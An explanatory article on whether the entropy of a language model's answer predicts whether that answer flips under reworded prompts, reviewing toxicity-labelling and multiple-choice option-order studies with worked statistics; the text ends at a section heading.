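# Does entropy predict which language model answers flip when the prompt changes?

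## Entropy, margins and flipped answers

Large language models are often used as classifiers. A user supplies a case and a question with a short list of permitted answers (toxic or not toxic, yes or no, A to D), and the model returns one of them. The answer should depend only on the case, but it also depends on the wording. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma 4B, a Google model for medical images. The model answered "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and "No" to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" about the same image, although a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) shows an even smaller change altering the answer: GPT-3.5 classifies a question differently once a programmer adds a grammatical article to the definition of one class.

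The prompt is the text the model receives. A prompt variation is a change to that text that should not change the correct answer, such as a paraphrase, a new output format or an added greeting. A flip occurs when the model answers the same item differently under two prompts. A flip is different from an error, because when a model gives opposite answers to two equivalent yes/no questions, one of the answers is right.

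A model's answers may be more likely to flip when the model was unsure to begin with. Shannon entropy is the usual measure of this uncertainty, so one can test the idea by checking whether the entropy of an answer under one prompt predicts whether the answer will flip under another. If it does, a user can identify the fragile answers from a single run, without writing and running dozens of paraphrases.

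### From next-word probabilities to a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A classifier needs only a few of these. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the standard recipe: keep the probabilities of the tokens that stand for labels, rescale them so that they add up to 1, and take the largest. For a prompt $p$ and a set of labels $C$,

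$$P(c \mid p; C) = \frac{P(c \mid p)}{\sum_{c' \in C} P(c' \mid p)}, \qquad \hat{y} = \operatorname{argmax}_{c \in C} P(c \mid p; C).$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.04 to "yes", 0.26 to "No", 0.01 to "no" and the remaining 0.19 to tokens that mean neither. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) recommends combining spelling variants of the same label, which gives 0.54 for yes and 0.27 for no. Leaving out the 0.19 and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 gives 0.67 for yes and 0.33 for no, so the answer is yes.

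For yes/no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, compute the probability of yes from the logits of "Yes" and "No", $z_+$ and $z_-$, as $\sigma(z_+ - z_-)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The difference between the two logits is the margin in log-odds. A margin of 0 means 50/50, 2.2 means 90/10 and 4.6 means 99/1. A margin can also be the difference in probability between the two most likely answers, which is 0.8 for 90/10.

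When labels are several tokens long, the first token may not be enough to distinguish them. For example, a classifier of bank queries may have to choose between "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which start with the same token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) arranges such labels as a tree of tokens and follows the branches to compute each label's probability. Another method adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each label and applies the softmax to the sums. Some researchers first divide each sum by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing long labels, but *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) warns that the result is a heuristic and no longer the model's probability distribution over the labels.

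Summing a label's token log-probabilities can produce a different answer from averaging them. Suppose a three-token label has a summed log-probability of −3 and a five-token label has −4. The sums give the first label 73% and the second 27%. The averages are −1.0 and −0.8, which give the first label 45% and the second 55%. The answer changes and the entropy rises from 0.84 bits to 0.99, even though the prompt is the same. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that these scores belong to particular strings of tokens, so two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores.

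Entropy computed from first-token probabilities is also misleading when the first token isn't the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes replies that open with a token outside the label set and give the answer later, and replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token could be mistaken for option A.

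### The entropy formula

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced the measure for signals sent over a channel. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The surprise of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, which is 0 for a certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and 3.3 bits for a one-in-ten event. The lecture notes *Information&Entropy* require a measure of surprise to be continuous and non-negative, to depend only on the probability, and to add up over independent events. Only the logarithm meets these requirements, up to a choice of unit. Entropy is the average surprise. For an answer split 90/10 between two options, the likely option contributes 0.9 × 0.15 and the unlikely one 0.1 × 3.32, for a total of 0.47 bits. A 50/50 answer has 1 bit, the most that two options allow, and a 99/1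 answer has 0.08.

With $K$ options, the maximum entropy is $\log_2 K$ bits, or 2.32 bits for five options. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers divide the entropy by this maximum to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats), but the normalised value is the same.

### Four quantities under one name

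The formula accepts any probability distribution, and studies of flipping have fed it at least four.

Output entropy is the entropy of the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers under one prompt. A user can compute it from a single pass through the model if the probabilities are visible, but many commercial services do not show them.

Repeat-sampling entropy can be calculated from the answers alone. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) run the same prompt $k$ times with random sampling switched on and apply Shannon's formula to the share of runs that gave each answer. The result is zero if all runs agree and $\log k$ if no two do. They use $k = 5$, so only a few values are possible, including 0 bits for a unanimous result, 0.72 for a 4–1 split, 0.97 for 3–2 and 1.37 for 3–1–1.

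Five draws give only a coarse estimate of entropy. If an answer's true probabilities are 90/10, all five draws agree 59% of the time, and the measured entropy is then zero. Arana and colleagues also sample at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature rescales the logits before each draw, and values below 1 favour the leading answer, so for a one-token answer the chance that all five draws agree rises to 81%. However, repeat sampling works where output entropy is hard to read, such as when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and the reasoning varies between runs.

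Across-prompt entropy is the entropy of the answers that a model gives to one item over many prompt variations. Errica and colleagues call it sensitivity. They take $Q$ rewordings of the task (30 in their experiments), average the model's class probabilities over them, and compute the normalised entropy of the average:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_i), \qquad S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} \bar p(y \mid x) \ln \bar p(y \mid x),$$

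where $x$ is the item, $\rho_i$ is the $i$-th rewording and $C$ is the number of classes. If each prompt yields one definite answer, the average is simply a tally of answers. If one averages graded probabilities instead, something else gets in. An item at 55/45 under every rewording never flips, yet its average is 55/45 and its entropy is 0.99. An item at 99/1 under half the rewordings and 1/99 under the other half flips constantly, and its entropy is 1. The tally separates these two items and the averaged probabilities barely do, because they mix uncertainty under each prompt with disagreement between prompts.

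Annotator entropy is the entropy of the labels that human annotators gave to one item, so it measures disagreement among people. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) used it in the first well-known test of whether entropy predicts which answers flip.

Output entropy and repeat-sampling entropy can both predict flips, because a researcher can measure them before writing any paraphrases. Annotator entropy can predict flips only indirectly, if the texts that divide people are also the texts on which the model's probabilities are spread out, which is a separate hypothesis. Across-prompt entropy can't predict flips because it records flips that have already happened. Errica and colleagues describe output uncertainty as orthogonal to their sensitivity measure. This is true of the definitions, since one fixes the prompt and the other varies it, but whether the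 two rise and fall together from item to item still needs to be tested.

### Keeping the predictor apart from the outcome

The worst version of the test would correlate across-prompt entropy with the flip rate, because the two rank yes/no items identically for any model, even one that answers at random. If a share $q$ of the prompts produce the minority answer to an item, two prompts drawn at random (with replacement) disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Both this probability and the across-prompt entropy increase as $q$ goes from zero to one half.

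A researcher can accidentally make the test partly circular by averaging output entropy over the original prompt and the paraphrase. Suppose two items both have a 95/5 split between two answers under the original prompt, which gives an output entropy of 0.29 bits. A paraphrase leaves the first item unchanged and moves the second to 45/55, so the second item's answer flips. The average entropy is 0.29 bits for the stable item and 0.64 bits for the one that flipped, so entropy seems to have predicted the flip. But the two items had the same entropy under the original prompt, and the difference in the averages comes entirely from the paraphrase, where the flip happened.

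So the predictor should come from one prompt and the flips from others. Counting flips still requires the answer to the first prompt as a baseline, but this isn't a problem because the answers to the other prompts are new information.

*PSF-Med* counts an item as flipping if the answer to any of its paraphrases differs from the answer to the original question. This any-paraphrase flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, five paraphrases will flip about 23% of items at least once. The pairwise flip rate, which is the share of question and paraphrase pairs with different answers, does not grow with the number of paraphrases. A comparison of two studies therefore has to account for which rate each one reports, and for the noise floor, which is the flip rate when the identical prompt is run again.

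### Why uncertain answers should flip more

High-entropy yes/no answers should flip more easily because they lie near the classifier's decision boundary, where the log-odds margin is zero. A rewording changes the model's internal computation a little and so shifts the margin a little. Suppose it lowers the margin of a yes answer by one. An answer at 60/40 has a margin of 0.41, so it drops to −0.59 and flips. An answer at 90/10 drops to about 77/23 and one at 99/1 to about 97/3, so both stay yes. Sadanandan and Behzadan expect entropy to predict flips for this reason, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives a formal bound on how far a rewording can move an answer's log-probability.

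How strongly entropy predicts flips depends on the shifts, which entropy under one prompt doesn't directly measure. If the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a 60/40 answer flips in about 34% of rewordings, a 90/10 answer in about 1.4%, and a 99/1 answer almost never. With a standard deviation of 2, the 90/10 answer flips about 14% of the time and the 99/1 answer about 1%. If some items have much larger shifts than others, a confident answer to one of them can flip more often than an uncertain answer to an item with smaller shifts.

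The shifts may also favour one answer. If a rewording always pushes towards no, a narrow yes flips and an equally narrow no becomes less likely to flip, although both have the same entropy. The boundary argument therefore supports only a tendency across items. Sadanandan and Behzadan state that they do not claim the probability of a flip always rises with entropy.

For two options it makes no difference whether one ranks items by entropy or by margin. The probability depends only on the margin, and the entropy falls steadily as the probability moves away from one half in either direction, so the item with the smallest margin is always the item with the highest entropy. With more options this breaks down. Consider two five-way answers:

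| Probabilities | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Margin in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 bit | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.77 bits | 0.76 | 0.5 |

The second answer, with one option at 0.6 and four at 0.1, has higher entropy than the first, whose two options are tied. But the first has the smaller margin, and margin seems to be the better guide to flips. A tiny shift can decide between tied options, while an option at 0.1 needs a large shift to overtake one at 0.6. The second answer has four options that could overtake the leader, but if the log-odds gap between the leader and each of them shifts with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one does is below 15%, compared with 50% for the tied pair.

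Arana and colleagues prefer entropy to the margin between vote counts because entropy takes in the whole distribution, while the margin ignores how the minority answers are spread. But they want to detect wrong answers, and a measure that does this well may not predict flips well. A weak correlation between entropy and flipping on multiple-choice questions could therefore mean either that uncertainty has little to do with flips or that entropy is the wrong way to summarize that uncertainty.

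### Scoring the prediction

Studies of flipped answers mostly report either a Pearson correlation or an AUROC. Six invented yes/no items, with ten rewordings each, are enough to show what these two measure.

| Item | Probability of top answer | Output entropy (bits) | Rewordings that flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.29 | 4 of 10 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 of 10 |
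| D | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 of 10 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3 of 10 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |

The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For each item one takes the distance of its entropy $x_i$ from the average entropy and the distance of its flip rate $y_i$ from the average flip rate, multiplies the two distances, adds up the products and rescales:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}} .$$

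The correlation $r$ lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that high-entropy items flip less. Here $r$ is 0.47. Its square is 0.22, so a straight-line fit on entropy accounts for 22% of the variance in flip rates, leaving 78% unexplained. Squaring is useful for small correlations because they can seem stronger than they are, as with an $r$ of 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variance.

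Item B, a confident answer that flips often, is the main reason $r$ is not higher in the table. Without it, $r$ would be 0.77. One exception can lower $r$ this much because the table has only six items. In a dataset of thousands, it would take a whole class of such exceptions.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how well a score orders the items, whether or not the relationship is linear. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen flipping item above a randomly chosen stable one. Items B, E and F flip at least once and A, C and D never do, so there are nine pairs of a flipping item and a stable one. E and F each have higher entropy than all three stable items, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. B has higher entropy than A but not C or D, which adds a seventh. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect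 ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that flipping items tend to rank below stable ones.

AUROC and Pearson correlation can differ on the same data. If only the highest-entropy answers flipped, the AUROC could be 1.0 while the correlation was well below 1.0, because the relation would be a step rather than a line. Converting one measure into the other requires further assumptions, so a correlation of 0.4 in one study and an AUROC of 0.8 in another may or may not describe links of different strength.

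A high AUROC can also make a bad classifier look good. Sadanandan and Behzadan warn that a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will rarely flip, and its few flips will be easy to rank, but it is useless in the clinic. Even with a good classifier, most of the flagged items may be stable when flips are rare. Suppose 20 items in 1,000 flip, and an entropy threshold catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the stable items, which is about what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. Only 16 of the 212 flagged items flip.

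## Toxicity labels under 24 prompt variations

The test that used annotator entropy was a small part of Salinas and Morstatter's experiment on how far researchers could rely on language models to label data. They measured how often a model's answers changed with the prompt. They used 1,000 items from each of 11 classification tasks, including grammar, humour, sarcasm, film reviews, reading comprehension and toxic comments, which gave 11,000 answers per prompt variation. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, and the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They set the temperature to 0 so that each model favoured its most probable token at every step.

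The paper reports 24 variations but lists 23. Seven are output formats, such as JSON, XML, a Python list or no specified format. Seven are small perturbations: a space at the start or end of the prompt, one of three greetings, a "Thank you", or a question turned into a command. Five mention a tip, from "I won't tip" to a promise of $1,000. The last four are jailbreak prompts, which people use to get past a model's safety training. Some researchers add them when they need labels for offensive text. Salinas and Morstatter compare the output formats with the prompt that specifies no format, and the other variations with the prompt that asks for a Python list.

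### How many answers changed

Adding an output format to the prompt changed at least 10% of the answers. For GPT-3.5, a Python list changed the fewest, 1,484 of 11,000, and comma-separated values changed the most, 2,583. One space at the start of the prompt changed 570 of its answers, and one at the end changed 508. About 175 of the changes for each came from maths word problems, where the model writes out its working and returns a number instead of choosing a label. On toxic comments, a space changed only about 20 answers in 1,000.

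The Llama models were much less stable. This is what happened when the prompt began with "Hello.":

| Model | Answers changed, all tasks | Toxicity answers changed | Accuracy before and after, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 744 (7%) | 51 of 1,000 | 78.6% → 78.0% |
| Llama-70B | 1,378 (13%) | 227 of 1,000 | 65.0% → 63.3% |
| Llama-13B | 2,333 (21%) | 376 of 1,000 | 57.7% → 54.9% |
| Llama-7B | 4,745 (43%) | 294 of 1,000 | 41.8% → 42.9% |

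Llama-7B changed 43% of its answers, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point because flips from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out. Accuracy understates the number of flips even when it changes more. Asking GPT-3.5 for a Python list raised its accuracy on toxic comments from 82% to 91% and changed 152 answers. If all of these were valid labels, roughly 120 wrong answers became right and 30 right answers became wrong.

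Some variations changed accuracy a lot. Llama-70B was nine points less accurate with XML than with no specified format, and promising a $10 tip raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 42% to 53%.

### What the correlation compares

Salinas and Morstatter then ask why answers change, and whether the items whose answers change most are "confusing" to the model. They test this only on the toxicity task, because it includes individual annotators' labels. They use comments from a public dataset released by Jigsaw, keeping only those that at least 100 people had labelled.

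For each comment, they compute two entropies. Annotator entropy is their measure of confusion. Across-prompt entropy is the entropy of the model's predictions for the comment across a group of prompt variations. Over seven perturbations, a 6–1 split between the two labels gives 0.59 bits and a 4–3 split gives 0.99. They compute the Pearson correlation between the two entropies over the comments, separately for each model and each group of variations.

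Salinas and Morstatter tested whether a model flips more on the comments that people disagree about, not whether it flips more on the items it is unsure about. Neither quantity in that comparison is the model's output entropy. They did not use the probabilities that the models gave to "Toxic" and "Non-Toxic", and they could not get entropy from repeated sampling because they ran the models at temperature 0. The phrases "confusing to the model" and "prediction entropy" are easy to misread as descriptions of the model's uncertainty.

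### The correlations

Their answer is "Not really!", and these are the correlations behind it:

| Variations | GPT-3.5 | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.233 | −0.367 | −0.269 | −0.151 |
| Output formats | −0.067 | −0.233 | −0.168 | −0.079 |
| Small perturbations | 0.121 | −0.231 | −0.044 | 0.154 |
| Tipping | 0.124 | −0.161 | −0.154 | 0.091 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −0.378 | −0.358 | −0.354 | −0.405 |

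Sixteen of the 20 correlations are negative, so in most cases the answers changed more on comments that people agreed about. The paper reports p-values of 0.00 for all but three correlations (0.03 and 0.01 for output formats on GPT-3.5 and Llama-70B, and 0.17 for small perturbations on Llama-13B). But with 1,000 comments, a correlation of 0.06 is enough for a p-value of 0.05, so the low p-values are little evidence that the correlations are strong. The squared correlations are a better measure of strength. The strongest correlation, −0.405, accounts for 16% of the variance in across-prompt entropy. The strongest in the top row accounts for 13%, and the four positive ones account for between 1% and 2% each.

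Salinas and Morstatter conclude that confusion explains some of the changes but that "there are other factors at play". The unexplained 84% or more is weak evidence for other factors, because across-prompt entropy is a coarse measurement. Each small perturbation changed between 18 and 70 of GPT-3.5's 1,000 toxicity answers. These changes total 296, so at least 704 comments kept the same answer throughout and have an entropy of exactly zero. A smoothly varying predictor could not correlate perfectly with such an outcome, even if nothing else affected flips.

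The signs of the correlations are better evidence. Every row uses the same comments, with the same annotator entropy, yet GPT-3.5's correlation is +0.12 with small perturbations and −0.38 with jailbreak prompts, a gap far too wide to be sampling error. So the kind of prompt change matters enough to reverse the relationship. The top row therefore does not describe prompt variation in general. Only four of the 23 variations are jailbreak prompts, but they produced 84% of the changes from the Python-list baseline in GPT-3.5's toxicity answers and half of those in Llama-70B's.

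### Refusals and unreadable answers

Salinas and Morstatter count an invalid response as a changed answer, so many of these changes were not flips between labels. Under two of the jailbreak prompts, about 90% of GPT-3.5's responses were invalid, mostly because it refused to answer. On toxic comments, these two prompts changed 968 and 881 answers out of 1,000. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model to refuse these particular prompts, since the questions attached to them were harmless.

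Refusals certainly inflate the number of flips. It is less clear whether they also explain the negative correlations. They would have to fall unevenly across comments to do so, because refusing every comment would add the same amount of entropy to each. If refusals count as a third label, a comment that gets two refusals and two matching labels from the four jailbreak prompts has 1 bit of entropy, even though its label never flipped. A comment with one refusal and three matching labels has 0.81 bits. GPT-3.5 gave its usual answer to 119 comments under one of the two prompts. If most of those were comments that people disagree about, they would have lower across-prompt entropy than the rest and would pull the correlation down.

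This is conjecture, because Salinas and Morstatter don't report which comments escaped refusal, or whether refusals entered the entropy at all. Llama 2 also behaved differently, with its larger models giving fewer invalid responses under the two prompts that GPT-3.5 mostly refused and more under the other two. Llama-70B has the strongest negative correlation in the table, so if refusals caused it, they came from different prompts.

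A response can also be invalid without being a refusal. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote five variants of each of 150 questions, keeping the content the same, and ran them on five small models at temperature 0. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the variants often led the model to reply in conversational prose. About 22% of the responses to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word, and Liu and Meng report that the other 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. Those two shares leave no room for responses that gave a wrong but permitted label, so the 78% may be too high. Even so, an exact-match program would record many flips where the model had only changed its style of reply. Task type predicted the problem better than model choice did.

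Salinas and Morstatter's program also tried to parse badly formatted answers, which would have caught some of these cases. But Llama-7B probably still produced many unreadable answers under ordinary prompts. It scored 33% on a task that involved choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects, where guessing would get about half right. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that when two models that read images fell below chance accuracy, 90–98% of their output was malformed. A third model lost half its accuracy without producing any malformed answers. Below-chance accuracy is therefore a warning sign of malformed output, although models can also give wrong labels in the correct format.

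With the Python-list prompt, Llama-7B labeled 67% of the toxicity comments correctly, so at most 33% of its answers can have been unreadable. The limit for GPT-3.5, which labeled 91% correctly, is 9%.

### Prompts that favour one label

A different mechanism could produce negative correlations even when all the answers are valid. For example, 60 of 100 comments might be plainly harmless while the other 40 divide the annotators. A cautious model might label the 60 non-toxic and the 40 toxic under an ordinary prompt, then label everything toxic under a second prompt. Only the labels of the 60 harmless comments would flip, so the correlation between flips and annotator entropy would be −1. This would happen even if the model had been unsure about every contested comment and certain about every harmless one.

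Something similar happened to GPT-3.5. When Salinas and Morstatter repeated the experiment without specifying an output format, one of the jailbreak prompts led it to answer "Toxic" for over 99% of the comments. With the Python-list format, the same prompt changed 320 of 1,000 toxicity answers and cut accuracy from 91% to 69%. Across all tasks, GPT-3.5 refused this prompt less than 3% of the time, so most of those 320 changes must have been real changes of label. The contested comments may have been mostly ones the model already called toxic, but this is conjecture because the paper doesn't break the flips down by starting label.

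Random variation between runs is a less likely cause of the pattern. Salinas and Morstatter report no rerun of an identical prompt, so the number of answers that would change by chance is unknown. But some of the changes were clearly systematic, because the number of Llama-70B answers that changed rose with the size of the promised tip, from 1,846 at $1 to 2,036 at $10, 2,343 at $100 and 2,677 at $1,000.

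### Human disagreement and model uncertainty

For toxicity, annotator entropy may be a poor stand-in for the model's uncertainty. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), which also measures annotator entropy on toxic comments, distinguishes two causes of high entropy. The text may be hard to classify, or people may legitimately disagree about what counts as toxic. In the second case, each annotator may be quite sure, and a model that assigns high probability to one group's label will have low output entropy even when annotator entropy is high.

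In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that training can widen the gap, because developers usually train models on a single majority label, which makes them overconfident on contested texts. If three of five annotators call a comment offensive, the training label is "offensive", and the standard loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1 rather than 0.6. Lu and colleagues propose training that rewards a model when its stated confidence matches the share of annotators behind each label. Their argument applies most directly to models trained on majority labels, and it isn't known how much such training GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 had.

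The effect of a poor stand-in is easy to calculate in a simple case. If annotator entropy were related to flips only through the model's uncertainty, and all the relationships were linear, then

$$r_{\text{annotators, flips}} = r_{\text{annotators, model}} \times r_{\text{model, flips}} .$$

If annotator entropy had a correlation of 0.25 with output entropy, and output entropy had a correlation of 0.5 with flips, multiplying the two would give 0.125 between annotator entropy and flips. That is almost exactly what GPT-3.5 shows for small perturbations. The weak positive correlations are therefore compatible with a moderate link between a model's uncertainty and its flips, but they are equally compatible with the two values swapped, which would make that link weaker. Later researchers tested the link using the model's own probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The negative correlations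 are harder to fit, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. Either models are more certain where people disagree, or flips depend on something besides uncertainty, such as refusals or a push towards one label.

The size of the first factor for current models depends on the task. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to state a probability for each category and compared the answers with repeated human labels. In the news task, five people had labelled each sentence as factual, opinion or mixed. For sentences they called factual or opinion, all three models tended to give higher probabilities to labels that more people had chosen, but there was no such trend for sentences they called mixed.

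Wang and Li also measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the human vote shares. Keeping the probabilities, instead of only the top label, cut this distance by almost half on the news sentences. On hate speech it cut the distance by 9% for Luna, 16% for Qwen3 and 23% for Sonnet 5. These gains don't show that the models were less certain about the comments that divided the annotators, because a model that gave 80/20 every time would also come closer to a split vote than one that gave 100/0. Wang and Li found that the relationship between how concentrated the probabilities were and how much the annotators agreed varied by dataset and model. The models also wrote these probabilities out as text, so they may differ from the token probabilities used to calculate output entropy.

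The closest later study to Salinas and Morstatter's comes from political science and mostly suggests the opposite. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and independently labelled each text yes or no. It then gave seven open-weight models the same texts under 64 prompts, made by including or leaving out each of six parts of the instructions, such as the definition of the topic or the classification rules. It also ran each model ten times on the full prompt at a temperature of 1 and counted a text as unstable if its label changed at least once. This second test comes closer to measuring the model's own uncertainty.

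| Model | Across-prompt entropy, coders agree | Across-prompt entropy, coders split | Unstable over ten runs, coders agree | Unstable over ten runs, coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.10 | 0.37 | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.09 | 0.31 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.17 | 0.32 | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 2% | 2% |
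| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 12% | 15% |

The entropies here, in bits, come from the seven studies on which the human coders agreed best. For every model except Mistral 7B, across-prompt entropy was roughly two to four times as high on texts the coders disagreed about as on texts they agreed about. The other seven studies show the same pattern, with the same exception. The link between human disagreement and label changes across repeated runs was less consistent, and Nakamura and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B almost never changed their labels between runs, so there was little instability to predict. They did change their labels between prompts, mostly on texts that people found hard.

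Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Leaving out a classification rule removes information, which should matter most for borderline texts, whereas a greeting or a tip adds no information about the task. Nakamura and colleagues also compare texts from seven studies at a time, so one study with a vague definition could raise both the number of split votes and the number of changed labels, even if the two are unrelated within that study. Salinas and Morstatter used a single task, so this could not have affected their result. Also, none of the 64 prompts was a jailbreak.

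The models also differ in age and ability. Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model that Nakamura and colleagues tested, has nearly the same entropy on easy and hard texts. In the less reliable half of the studies, its entropy was lower on hard texts (0.41 bits) than on easy ones (0.48 bits). Llama-7B, the smallest model in the 2024 study, has a correlation of −0.23 even for small perturbations, whereas the correlations for GPT-3.5 and Llama-70B are positive. Weak models may follow instructions so loosely that changing the prompt can flip their answer on any text. Flips may be concentrated on hard texts only in models that handle easy ones reliably, but two weak models are too few to establish this explanation.

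## Multiple-choice questions: reordered options, rewritten instructions and small edits

The toxicity experiment compared flips with disagreement among people. Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct comparison, because a researcher can read the probability the model gave each letter and see how close the top two were. The researcher can also vary the prompt by reordering the options without changing any wording.

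### Reordered options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five benchmarks with the options reordered. They used the correct answers to look for the orders that helped each model most and least, and computed its accuracy under both. They call the difference between the two accuracies the sensitivity gap. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong don't affect the gap, so it is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others.

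| Benchmark | Options | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 gap | InstructGPT accuracy | InstructGPT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 84.3% | 22.9 | 72.3% | 43.1 |
| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% | 13.1 | 64.0% | 74.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% | 53.0 | 33.0% | 70.0 |
| High school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% | 41.8 | 44.8% | 66.5 |
| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% | 24.8 | 48.6% | 50.6 |

Even on logical deduction, where GPT-4 was 92% accurate, its answers to 13% of the questions were right with some orders of the options and wrong with others. These are worst-case figures, like the any-paraphrase flip rate, because five options have 120 possible orders and a question counts if just one of them changes whether the answer is right.

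Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is uncertain which of its top two or three options is correct and also favours options in certain positions, in a way that depends on the question.

A simple calculation shows what each part does. Suppose that only options X and Y are serious candidates. Let $d$ be the log-odds margin of X over Y that comes from their content, and let $b$ be a bonus that the model gives to whichever of the two comes first. The margin of X is then

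$$m = \begin{cases} d + b & \text{if X comes first} \\ d - b & \text{if Y comes first,} \end{cases}$$

and the answer flips if $b$ is larger than the absolute value of $d$. Take a bonus of 1. If $d$ is 0.4, the model gives X 80% when X comes first and 35% when Y does, so the answer flips. If $d$ is 2.2, the model gives X 96% and 77%, so X wins both times. Uncertainty about the content determines whether reordering can flip the answer, and position bias determines which way an uncertain answer falls.

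The calculation also shows that entropy measured under a single order can mislead, because the measured margin already includes the bonus. Suppose X comes first in two questions. In one, $d$ is 0.9 and the model gives X 87%. In the other, $d$ is −1.1 and the model gives Y 52%. Swapping the options flips the first answer, because X loses its bonus. In the second question, Y gains the bonus and rises to 89%. The answer that flips is therefore the one that had lower entropy. If every question had the same strong position bias, a user would need to know the chosen option's position as well as its probability to predict flips.

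### The evidence for the conjecture

In their 2023 version, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had no direct measure of either model's confidence, so they looked for indirect signs of uncertainty. One sign was that the sensitivity gap rises with the error rate. The two have a correlation of 0.81 across the ten pairs of values in the table above, but this compares benchmarks and can't show which questions within a benchmark flip.

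The other two signs are weak evidence. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. But reordering changed whether InstructGPT was right on 43% to 74% of questions, depending on the benchmark, so chance would produce an overlap of about that size. The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. They give no figure for the stable questions, so the models may have answered yes to nearly everything.

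There is better evidence that flips come from competition between two options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had each model rank the options, then kept only its top two. GPT-4's top two included the right answer for 95% of the CommonsenseQA questions, but its accuracy was only 84% when it chose between those two. So most of its errors came from choosing the wrong one of the two. The researchers take this as evidence of position bias, although a model that preferred the wrong option regardless of order would give the same result.

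They then tested the effect of position by moving the finalists. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 6.4 points with the right answer at A and its rival at E, and fell by 8.0 points with the two swapped. These two placements alone account for 63% of the sensitivity gap. InstructGPT had the opposite bias. Its accuracy rose by 14.9 points with the right answer at E and fell by 16.0 points with the right answer at A. When they fixed GPT-4's finalists in neighbouring positions and shuffled the other three options, only 23% of the gap remained.

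### Margins and flips in 41 models

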